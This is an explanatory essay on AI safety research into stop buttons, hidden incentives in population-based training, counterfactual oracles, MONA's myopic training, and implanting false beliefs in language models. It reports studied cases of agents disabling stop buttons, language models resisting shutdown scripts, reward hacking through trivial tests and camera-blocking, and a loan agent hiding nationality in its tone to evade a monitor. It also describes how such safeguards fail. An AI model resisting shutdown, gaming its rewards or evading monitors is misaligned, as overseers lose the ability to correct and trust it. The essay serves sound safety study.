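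The first of two small tests is a prediction task. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds 0.25 to its error and removes the second number's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25. A learner passes if it predicts zero anyway, because then it isn't manipulating its own data.

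In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating yields 0 per step, and always defecting yields −1/2. The agent has a discount factor of 0, so it should count only the current reward and defect. Defecting is the safe result here because it shows that the agent isn't giving up current reward to change its future circumstances.

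Learners almost always passed both tests without population-based training, but large populations trained with it often failed. Failures became more common as the population grew (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and as the intervals between rounds of selection got shorter, because larger populations gave selection more learners to choose from and shorter intervals meant it happened more often.

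### Why selection has this effect

Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested each separately. One is that selection works on a longer time scale than the learner. Population-based training compares scores at the end of an interval, by which time a learner has benefited from its earlier actions. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with a second learning process that adjusted the agent to maximize its total reward over T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

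Population-based training caused failures even at T = 1, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between past and present actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it now receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation. An agent that has just switched to defecting earns 1/2 and gets copied. If it defects again on the next step, it earns −1/2, while the steady cooperators earn 0 and replace it. Comparing single-step rewards can therefore favor cooperation, even though cooperating never raises the reward for the current step.

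The same correlation can mislead a single Q-learning agent even without selection. Suppose 90% of its cooperative actions follow cooperation, and 90% of its defections follow defection. Its average reward is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for cooperating and 0.9 × (−½) + 0.1 × ½ = −0.4 for defecting. Cooperation therefore gets the higher Q-value, even though defecting would earn ½ more at any step. In the experiment, Q-learning failed in 3 of 5 runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

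These failures occurred only when the agent began with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its first step always followed cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. In a larger set of 30 runs that used this start, the agent failed in 10. Some failures lasted 50,000 steps, so they weren't just a brief phase of early learning.

Q-learning ignored interruptions in the tests by Langlois and Everitt but responded to a hidden effect here because the agent can't observe the state, which in this test is its own previous action. The convergence theorem assumes that the table has a separate entry for every state, so it doesn't apply here. If the agent could observe its previous action, it would compare cooperating with defecting after the same previous action and find that defecting always earns more. Real agents rarely observe everything that matters, so a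 discount factor of 0 isn't enough to guarantee that they ignore the future.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a countermeasure called context swapping. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor, so selection no longer favors cooperation.

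In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen in learners without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures in every run.

It didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a content recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used for their path-specific objectives. Recommendations in this simulation change users' interests and their loyalty to the site. Population-based training, with 20 networks selected for accuracy every ten steps, made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster.

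Some of the extra change could come from better recommendations, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, networks with population-based training still caused more change than those without it, and at low accuracy they caused less. Apparently only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

Adding context swapping to population-based training made no significant difference to these changes. The researchers suggest the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies drift apart. Once one copy has mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, a network that moves between them needs to behave differently in each. In the two small tests, the best behavior was the same in every copy.

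### Policy gradients

All of these systems are tiny, and developers mostly train today's language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which don't need a table of action values. A policy-gradient method runs the policy and makes actions more likely if the reward that followed was higher than expected. This is the real reward, after any losses from interruptions. For the ten-step robot, runs that start with work average 5.5 and runs that start with disabling the button earn 9, so the method makes disabling more likely.

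The experiments fit this account. In Leike and colleagues' grid, A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the interruption, but Rainbow did not. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, doesn't match any of their four objectives. In their test, three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a modification made the agent more likely to carry out the actions its policy disfavored. Evolution strategies learned to favor the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the two better actions and earned the least, −0.54. They left a precise description of REINFORCE's behavior to future work.

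More recent theory concerns safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. It proves that the highest achievable values are the same either way, and that for A2C and similar methods every update is identical too. With Q-learning, designers can hide an interruption by choosing which action to record. The corresponding choice has no effect in A2C, because A2C estimates the value of each state from the rewards that really followed. The proof does not cover PPO, a popular policy-gradient method with additional modifications.

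*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) concludes that on-policy methods have to store the action the agent proposed before the filter changed it, so they learn in a world that the filter keeps safe. The agent may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. Off-policy methods can store either the proposed action or the filtered one.

Engineers often penalize the agent for each correction so that it learns to propose safe actions by itself. Markgraf and colleagues analyze this penalty for a filter that the agent can't influence. If an agent could fool or disable its filter, the penalty would also give it an incentive to do so. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2018) in which an agent did learn to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter.

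### Large models and selection among training runs

No published experiment seems to repeat the Off-Switch or hidden-incentive tests with different update rules on a large network. Studies of shutdown in language models are only indirect evidence. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

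An instruction to comply lowered the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% or less in two of the three models and to 72% in the third. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to carry out the shutdown. This sensitivity to wording suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. The experiment didn't train the models or compare training methods, so it can't show whether an update rule led them to avoid interruptions.

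Selection among large models is already in use. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the population method to the later stages of a language model's training. The program keeps changing settings such as the learning rate, and the training history behind the best model moved back and forth between quite different regimes. The paper analyzes how well models learn under this process. It is still unknown whether such selection can reveal hidden incentives in a language model. On puzzles with fixed answers there may be little to reveal, because a model's answer to one puzzle doesn't change the next. The risk is greater if developers select models by their results with the same users over several weeks.

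Selection outside an algorithm can have the same effect. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which someone keeps the one that did best in the last game. This favors agents that used the first 99 games to make the last one easier. A method that optimizes one step at a time, such as MONA, could lose its protection in the same way if developers chose among its training runs by long-term results.

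This can easily happen with the ten-step robot. Suppose developers train 100 robots with Q-learning, and 99 leave the button alone while one disables it because of an accident in training. The developers try each robot once in the real world and keep one with the highest score. The robot that disables its button scores 9. About half of the others escape a press and score 10, so the developers keep one of those.

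Now suppose the developers average 20 trials per robot. A robot that leaves its button alone reaches an average of 9 only if the overseers stop it at most twice in 20 trials, which has a probability of about 1 in 5,000. About 98% of the time, the developers will then pick the robot that disables its button. Measuring more accurately has made the result worse because they are measuring reward under the real dynamics.

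Developers could avoid this by comparing scores only from trials without a press, in which the robots that leave the button alone score 10 and the other scores 9. Leike and colleagues similarly judge their agents by the reward in uninterrupted episodes. They warn that this measure can fail if an agent can detect in advance whether someone will interrupt it, and that training on it directly can introduce a bias.

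## Can a learning agent rediscover what was removed from its model?

Developers who compare robots by their real earnings can bring back behavior that an altered model had removed. An agent can also return to the real dynamics by itself if it works out from its observations what its model leaves out. Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop the idea of effective disbelief, showed how this can happen in a thought experiment.

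### A false belief that stops mattering

Armstrong imagines an agent that assigns a probability of exactly zero to President Kennedy having been assassinated. No evidence can raise that probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is zero.

At first the agent behaves strangely. If it were in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home. Just after the shooting, it would decide that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. It would look for the conspirators, but nobody would confess and every lead would fail. Eventually it would conclude that the conspirators are extremely thorough and will probably fake the next document too. It would therefore expect that document to support the official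 account, just as everyone else does.

After a long enough search, the agent may even give up on the conspiracy. A perfect, undetectable conspiracy may come to seem even less likely than Lee Harvey Oswald missing at the same moment that the president's head exploded from natural causes. The agent then believes in a single miracle that left no physical trace. Its belief about 1963 is still false, but its predictions are almost the same as everyone else's.

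The agent's beliefs can change quickly. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one against a perfect conspiracy. If there were a conspiracy, every piece of evidence would point to an assassination. Otherwise, only 1% would. Each piece that points to an assassination therefore multiplies the odds of a conspiracy by 100. After three such pieces the odds are even, and after five they are 10,000 to 1 in favor. The agent then assigns a 99.99% probability to the sixth piece also pointing to an assassination.

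*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a general limit on such errors. If a Bayesian predictor starts with a weight w on the true source of its data, its expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w), however long it runs. The Kennedy agent gives the true history no weight, but a perfect conspiracy would produce the same observations, so the weight on the conspiracy can serve as w. If that weight is one in a million, the limit is 13.8, so the agent's probabilities can be wrong by 0.5 or more only about 55 times on average. A smaller weight allows more errors, but as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, the predictor still does well as long as the weight isn't zero.

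Designers might try to make the false belief last by ruling out the observations that would contradict it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins (1962): if two agents start with different beliefs but agree on which events have probability zero, their probabilities for all future events become close as they observe the same data. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that agreement on which events have probability zero is also essentially necessary for this to happen. A robot's predictions can therefore stay wrong forever only if its model gives zero probability to something that may happen, such as the robot standing still after a press. If that happens, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, and the model no longer defines what the robot should expect next.

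A false belief about the past can therefore control a learning agent only until the agent has seen enough consequences of what actually happened.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system whose disbelief doesn't wear off in this way. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. In their example, a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. Investors and customers react to a published forecast, so the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 is wrong because it leads to a profit of 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 is self-fulfilling (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5), so an oracle rewarded for accuracy does best by giving it. A more capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers into releasing it.

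Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. It works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. This is called an erasure event.
3. If an erasure happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
4. If no erasure happens, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

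The reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o equals the average of F. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is E(F | E), the average of F when an erasure happens. For the company, that is 6. The oracle gains nothing by escaping, because its reward is fixed at 0 whenever someone reads the answer.

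This is an example of the effective disbelief that Armstrong and O'Rourke analyzed, where the disbelieved event is "somebody reads the answer" and the constant reward is 0. The oracle can know exactly how rare erasures are, so it has no false belief that evidence could correct. It also shuts down before it can learn from its readers' reactions.

In a small test, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when they were public. This is expected, because the network is designed to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecasts. Its users have to work out the effect of publication themselves.

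### Changing the future but not the past

The oracle's assumption has to change what the oracle expects after it answers, but not what it believes about the world before then. The Kennedy agent is the opposite case, because it believes in a false past but expects an eventually normal future.

To see why the past matters, suppose the company makes 6 in a normal month and 2 in a crisis, and one month in ten is a crisis. The oracle can't tell which kind of month it is. If erasures happen at random, the oracle answers 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. But if answers go unread only when a crisis keeps the staff too busy to read them, an unread answer implies a crisis. The oracle then answers 2, even in normal months.

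Armstrong therefore suggests triggering the event with a noisy wire, a quantum process or a chaotic one. The event needn't be truly random, as long as the oracle can't connect it to anything else about the past. Effective disbelief also always requires that the oracle can't influence the erasure.

The design can fail if people ask a second oracle, and read its answer, whenever an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the real profit is 7.8, so 7.8 becomes the first oracle's best answer. If each oracle serves as the other's backup and erasures are rare, both do best by forecasting 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that the design was supposed to prevent. The design therefore gives the forecast for a world without any oracle only if people don't ask the question again after an erasure.

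The design has two other drawbacks. The automated system must be able to judge the answer, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people test the treatment after the answer is erased. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, so if 1% are erased, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

Holtman avoids losing real answers by moving the erasure into the planning world. The oracle picks the answer that best predicts what happens next in that world, where people always see a blank screen. People in the real world always see the answer.

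The oracle has to predict how people react to a blank screen, but its record contains no blank screens. In the company example, profit in the record equals 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast. A learner that treats a blank screen as a forecast of 0 would predict 4.2 instead of 6. Occasionally erasing a real answer would supply the missing data. Holtman also suggests using records of people who received answers to other questions, since those answers contained no information about the current one. He notes that a second oracle remains a problem, because the people in the planning world may consult it when their screen is blank.

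### Can a deleted concept come back?

Holtman's agents with a stop button depend on a similar edit, which AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned in an online discussion with him. Byrnes pictures the world model of a very capable agent as an enormous network of connected concepts, which the agent learns from scratch and keeps revising. Engineers could block every inference that passes through the node for "I get turned off", but they would have to find that node first. The agent might also have four unconnected ways of representing the same thing, and the engineers would have to find all four. Even if they deleted the concept, the agent could work out again that it might be turned off, without ever having experienced it.

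Holtman replied that his edit doesn't require anyone to find the concept, because he makes it in the hand-written structure of the planning world, not in the learned prediction function L. The agent can know about the button from the start and correctly predict when people will press it, and still have no reason to plan around it.

The reply answers Byrnes's objection for agents with this structure, but safety then depends on L's accuracy. Holtman gives an example of a learning error that would restore the incentive. If L wrongly predicted that pressing the button sets off explosives in the agent's paperclip factory, the agent would try to prevent a press. He therefore wants the agent to start with a good approximation of its surroundings and to avoid large errors later.

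### When the model ignores the agent's choices

Some errors in L are harder to notice than imaginary explosives because they fit all the data. The planning world passes each possible action to L to predict what would follow. This works only if L connects the action to the right part of the modeled world, so that the action "turn left" makes the modeled robot turn left.

Holtman describes how this connection can fail. An agent may learn about its own computer by observing it or by reading the design documents on the internet. It could then learn a version of L that ignores the action the planning world passes to it, and instead simulates this computer and uses the simulation's output to move the modeled robot. This model can still match the whole record, because the real computer chose every recorded action. A table of what followed each past state would also match the record, and would be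 just as useless for comparing actions.

He suggests two remedies. The first relies on the tendency of learning systems to pick the simplest rule that fits the data, since "the robot carries out the recorded action" is simpler than a simulation of a whole computer. The second is for the agent to take some actions at random. If it picks 1% of its actions this way, a model that simulates its planning can't predict them and gets about 100 of every 10,000 steps wrong, while a model that uses the recorded action gets them right. But a random action may damage a safety interlock.

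Neither remedy fully covers the stop button. After a press, Holtman's agent only ever does nothing, so its record contains no other actions in that situation. Two rules then fit the record equally well:

- The robot always does what the action says.
- The robot does what the action says until someone presses the button, and then stands still whatever the action says.

The second rule brings the stop back into the planning world, although the engineers left it out of the part they wrote. Random exploration can't correct this, because a stopped robot doesn't explore. The preference for simplicity favors the first rule, but other evidence may favor the second, such as the robot having seen many machines whose stop buttons cut the power.

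Designers could add the missing data themselves by disconnecting the stop mechanism in a workshop, pressing the button, and recording how the motors respond to ordinary commands. The records would be accurate because the button in Holtman's design changes the action and not the motors. Holtman allows an agent to start with a record from earlier training runs, so designers could include the workshop data in that record.

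### How small a probability is enough

The robot only has to relearn a fairly small probability of being stopped before its behavior changes. As calculated earlier, the robot with ten time steps disables its button once the probability in its model of being stopped after step 1 exceeds 1/9, or about 11%.

Suppose the robot's model is uncertain between the two rules above, and the overseers press the button half the time. If the rule under which the robot stands still has weight w, then p = w/2. The robot disables the button once w exceeds 2/9, which can happen even when the correct rule has more than three times as much weight.

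Robots with longer jobs disable the button at lower values of p. With N steps, working is worth N − (N − 1)p and disabling the button is worth N − 1, so the threshold is 1/(N − 1), or about 0.1% for a job of 1,000 steps. An edit that removes 90% of the stop's effect would lower p from 0.5 to 0.05, which is enough to protect the button on the ten-step job but not on the 1,000-step one.

Suppose the robot has no hand-written planning structure and learns p from experience. Its designers start it with 100 artificial records of uninterrupted runs. If the overseers stop half of its real runs, its estimate of p is 14/128 = 0.109 after 28 runs and 15/130 = 0.115 after 30, and at about that point it begins to disable the button. Starting with 1,000 artificial records would delay this to about 286 runs. On a job of 1,000 steps, a robot with 100 artificial records would change its behavior soon after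 its first stop, because a single stop raises its estimate to about 1%.

Holtman's reply to Byrnes doesn't work for such a robot, or for a large neural network without a hand-written planning step. Engineers would have to find every place where the network represents being stopped, which Byrnes considers very difficult, and check again whenever the network learns more.

### Training with people who don't react

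Another approach is to train an agent in simulated worlds where its behavior has no effect on whether people want to stop it. *Stop button*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses two kinds of simulated world. In one, people try to stop the agent whatever it does, and the agent is rewarded if the button works and it shuts down. In the other, nobody ever tries to stop it, and it is rewarded for its ordinary task. The agent can't gain by frightening or reassuring people, because neither affects whether they want to stop it.

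The commenter So8res objected that real people do react to what an agent does. Once the agent notices this, its situation is unlike any in training, and its good behavior in training no longer gives much assurance. The agent also has a reason to look for the difference, since its reward depends on which kind of world it is in. It could do something frightening and watch whether people respond normally.

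The proposal's author replied that training wouldn't encourage such a test, because frightening people never changes their wishes in either kind of world. So8res answered in the comments on *Stop button* that a capable agent doesn't need a specific reward for running the test. Training on other tasks can teach it a general habit of finding out what is going on, which it may then apply to its overseers. Similarly, evolution never selected humans for inventing condoms, but it did select for general inventiveness and a desire for sex, and people combined the two.

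A later post, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, largely accepts the objection for anything more complicated than a stop button. A simple button may still work, because the agent shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, before it has seen much evidence that people react to it.

The post gives the example of an agent that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, the designers secretly choose a food, make the simulated guests ask for it at random moments, and reward the agent if the guests get it. The agent learns to listen to the guests because their words reveal the secret choice. But real guests object just after the agent suggests something they dislike. One such objection may be a coincidence, but if it keeps happening, the better explanation is that the guests are reacting to the agent. Their words then no longer reveal a secret choice, so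 the agent loses the reason it learned for listening to them.

More training doesn't easily solve this. Suppose that in training, an objection comes right after a suggestion 10% of the time by chance. This happens six times in a row in only about one in a million sequences, so training hardly penalizes an agent that would stop listening after six. A real conversation could produce six in a row within minutes. The author concludes that the real situation must not look astronomically unlikely by the standards of the training worlds.

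Neither side ran an experiment, so the exchange doesn't show how often trained agents would behave this way. The objection matters most for agents that can draw conclusions from what they observe after deployment, including policies with memory. Suppose the ten-step robot trained in worlds where something stopped it half the time, whether or not it had disabled its button, so it learned to leave the button alone. After deployment, it sees ten other robots with broken buttons all finish their work. In its training worlds, this would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The robot might treat it as luck and carry on, or infer that a broken button prevents stops and break its own. Its training didn't reward either response to such evidence.

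A robot with Holtman's planning structure could learn the same fact and still leave its button alone, but only if it learned that a press stops other robots without concluding that its own motors would stop responding to its commands after a press.

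## Do language models keep what they learned under artificial conditions?

Developers can alter the conditions a language model learns under, even though it has no hand-written planning step from which they could leave out a stop button. They can train it as if its actions had no later consequences, or teach it false facts about the world. Researchers test the first method by measuring what the model does after training. They test the second by trying to find out what it believes, which is harder to measure. Either method could fail if a model can detect that a situation is artificial and acts differently elsewhere.

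### Training as if the future ended after one step

*MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, presents a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would reject if they understood them, such as weakening a test and later exploiting the weakness.

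MONA drops the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning counts and adds an overseer's judgment instead:

maximize r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. MONA therefore ignores rewards beyond one step, a restriction that also protected the stop button in the robot example. The approval restores some of the lost foresight.

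Suppose the ten-step robot's overseers want it to work and leave its button alone. They give working an approval of 5 and disabling the button an approval of 0. Working then scores 1 + 5 = 6 and disabling scores 0, so the robot works. Now suppose that, to save the effort of judging, they set each action's approval to the average reward that follows it in real runs. That is 4.5 after working and 9 after disabling, so the totals are 5.5 and 9, and the robot disables the button. The robot still optimizes only one step, but the approval now includes the later rewards that each action leads to under the real dynamics.

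### Three tests against ordinary training

In each of the three main experiments, the researchers gave both training methods the same rewards. The only difference was how far later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The first model could therefore make the coding easier by writing correct but trivial tests.

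With ordinary training, the agent learned to do this after about 500 steps. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward. Later in training, it often wrote code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs per method, the ordinarily trained agents earned more of the reward the researchers optimized, but the MONA agents' code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

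In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

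The MONA agent reached about this level. The ordinary agent exceeded it, even though its monitor penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances favorably for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned about the thin margin for an English applicant with the same figures. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

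The monitor did little to cause this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the ordinary agent still used tone. They suggest the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when the camera saw a box go in, so the designers expected one box per episode. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents that planned only one step ahead, with approval based on the intended behavior, didn't learn this trick, while agents with long horizons did.

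The grid also provides the most direct evidence about whether behavior learned under one set of conditions survives training under another. The researchers took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the intended behavior. This is encouraging for repairing agents, but it also suggests that MONA's protection is easy to lose. Ordinary training on total reward in the same grid leads to blocking the camera, so later training a MONA agent that way would probably bring the behavior back.

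A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in the digits of their bids, but then went back to bidding up to their limits. Agents trained with MONA also bid up to their limits. Since ordinary training didn't produce the unwanted behavior, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

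### What the method costs and how it leaks

A MONA agent's performance is limited by its overseers' foresight. The researchers proved that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state, and is optimal if the expert is. Real overseers are less reliable. When approval in the grid was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, which made the camera trick more likely.

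MONA's largest drawback is that it loses good plans that nobody understands in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. The researchers therefore proposed MONA for systems whose mistakes people could no longer recognize, and advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could usually still detect and fix.

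Approval has to come from judging whether a plan looks good, so some convenient substitutes don't work. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent still optimized only one step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision, so nationality again affected the outcome.

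Outcomes can also influence approval through people's forecasts. If overseers use a prediction market to set approval, traders may notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseers would then reward the hint without knowing about it. A realistic simulator has a similar effect, but the agent gains nothing from real-world features that the simulator lacks.

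MONA doesn't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers have to choose steps small enough to judge, and an agent whose actions have larger effects needs smaller steps. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, because approval is part of its reward.

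Removing the incentive for a behavior from training does not guarantee that the model lacks that behavior. A language model may have learned long-term goals before this training started, and *MONA* warns that such a model could pursue reward hacks that the training never encouraged. The experiments compared behavior only in the agents' training environments or on similar programming problems. They support the claim that MONA changes what training teaches, but are much weaker evidence about what a model would do in a different job.

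### Implanting a false fact

Developers can also change what a model treats as true, rather than how it learns from its actions. *Believe It or Not* tested how deeply a model can be made to accept false facts, using 24 of them, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true. They had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens (word fragments) long, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

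The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the data could not contradict them. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as Kansas voters approving an abortion amendment that they actually rejected. The "subtle" facts were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The "egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

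A model can repeat a sentence without using it, so the researchers tested whether models used the false facts in tasks that didn't ask about them. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's equipment costs. Trained models generally used the false facts in such tasks, though the egregious facts were the main exception. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

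The researchers then tried to talk the models out of the false facts:

| Challenge | Effect on the implanted fact |
|---|---|
| Telling the model it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles | Slightly weaker |
| Asking it to find the error in a text that repeats the fact | Little change, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four rounds of debate with another language model | Mostly unchanged, weaker for some egregious facts |
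| Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before the answer | No consistent change |
| A web search that returns a detailed true account | Much weaker |

The reasoning test used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to think at length before it answers. In one case, it recalled that 350°F is common advice for cakes, weighed this against 450°F, and chose 450°F. Models switched between the truth and the falsehood while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, usually toward the truth when the falsehood was egregious and toward the falsehood when it was plausible. The researchers suggest that models may never have learned to question what they firmly believe. Later models could learn to do so.

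A model could also use a learned belief in one setting and reject it in another. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

For an agent that can look things up, the search test is the most serious. When the trained model was given a search result that described the real events, its belief in the false fact fell substantially. A model without that training often accepted the false fact when a search result supported it, even though it had known better. Both models deferred to whatever looked like an authoritative source, so the result doesn't prove that the trained model still knew the truth. But a safeguard that relies on the false belief is weakened either way.

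All of these challenges took place within a conversation, so they don't show whether further training on accurate documents would remove an implanted fact, or how long that would take.

### Does the model really believe it?

These researchers say a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if the fact were true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, an AI Alignment Forum post that replicated some of Anthropic's earlier results, treats measurement as the core problem. It argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs.

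*Believe It or Not* examined the model's internal activity as well as its answers. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the network activity each statement causes. Ordinary probes classified most implanted facts as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate them. These probes identified most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

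A successful probe doesn't prove disbelief either. The synthetic documents used words that express surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording. The wording also made implanted facts easy to discover by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained on five of these false facts, including the ones about cakes and Kansas. This training leaves traces that researchers can read by comparing a model's activity before and after it. Training on fewer documents makes the traces fainter, but *Believe It or Not* found that this also weakens the belief.

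Training a model to hide its doubts makes it even harder to measure what the model believes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a single model to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning its source, which raised the rate further. They warn that this reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making it believe the fact more strongly.

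They therefore also used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into words. When the original model processed a false statement from the prompt, the tool often produced words such as "false" and "wrong". It rarely did so for the trained model. This supports the claim that the training changed more than the model's choice of words. However, the main tests used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the researchers expect more capable models to be better at detecting when a statement in the prompt conflicts with their existing knowledge.

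### A false belief as a safeguard

Researchers already implant false facts in experimental models, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors or to set traps that reveal bad behavior. A developer might also want a deployed agent to believe that its stop button has no effect, or that nobody ever presses it. The results suggest three difficulties.

The belief is weakest against the kind of evidence a working agent meets. An agent that can search the web or read its own maintenance log may find a detailed account of the last time somebody stopped it. *Believe It or Not* advises developers who use the method in deployment to keep agents away from such evidence, which would be hard when an agent's job is to look things up. A language model can change its answer, whereas Armstrong's Kennedy agent could never give up its false belief, even though it came to predict the world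 correctly.

An implanted belief that does hold also affects behavior that the developers wanted to leave alone. Holtman's edit affects only the planning world, so his agent can still tell its operators correctly what the button does. A language model that believes its button does not work may tell its operators so, or skip preparations for a sudden stop, like the robot that dropped its load. The better an implanted fact spreads through the model's reasoning, the more widely such errors spread. When the researchers put trained models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm, the models gave that answer much more often than a model that was only pretending to believe it, for both the subtle facts and the false versions of earlier events.

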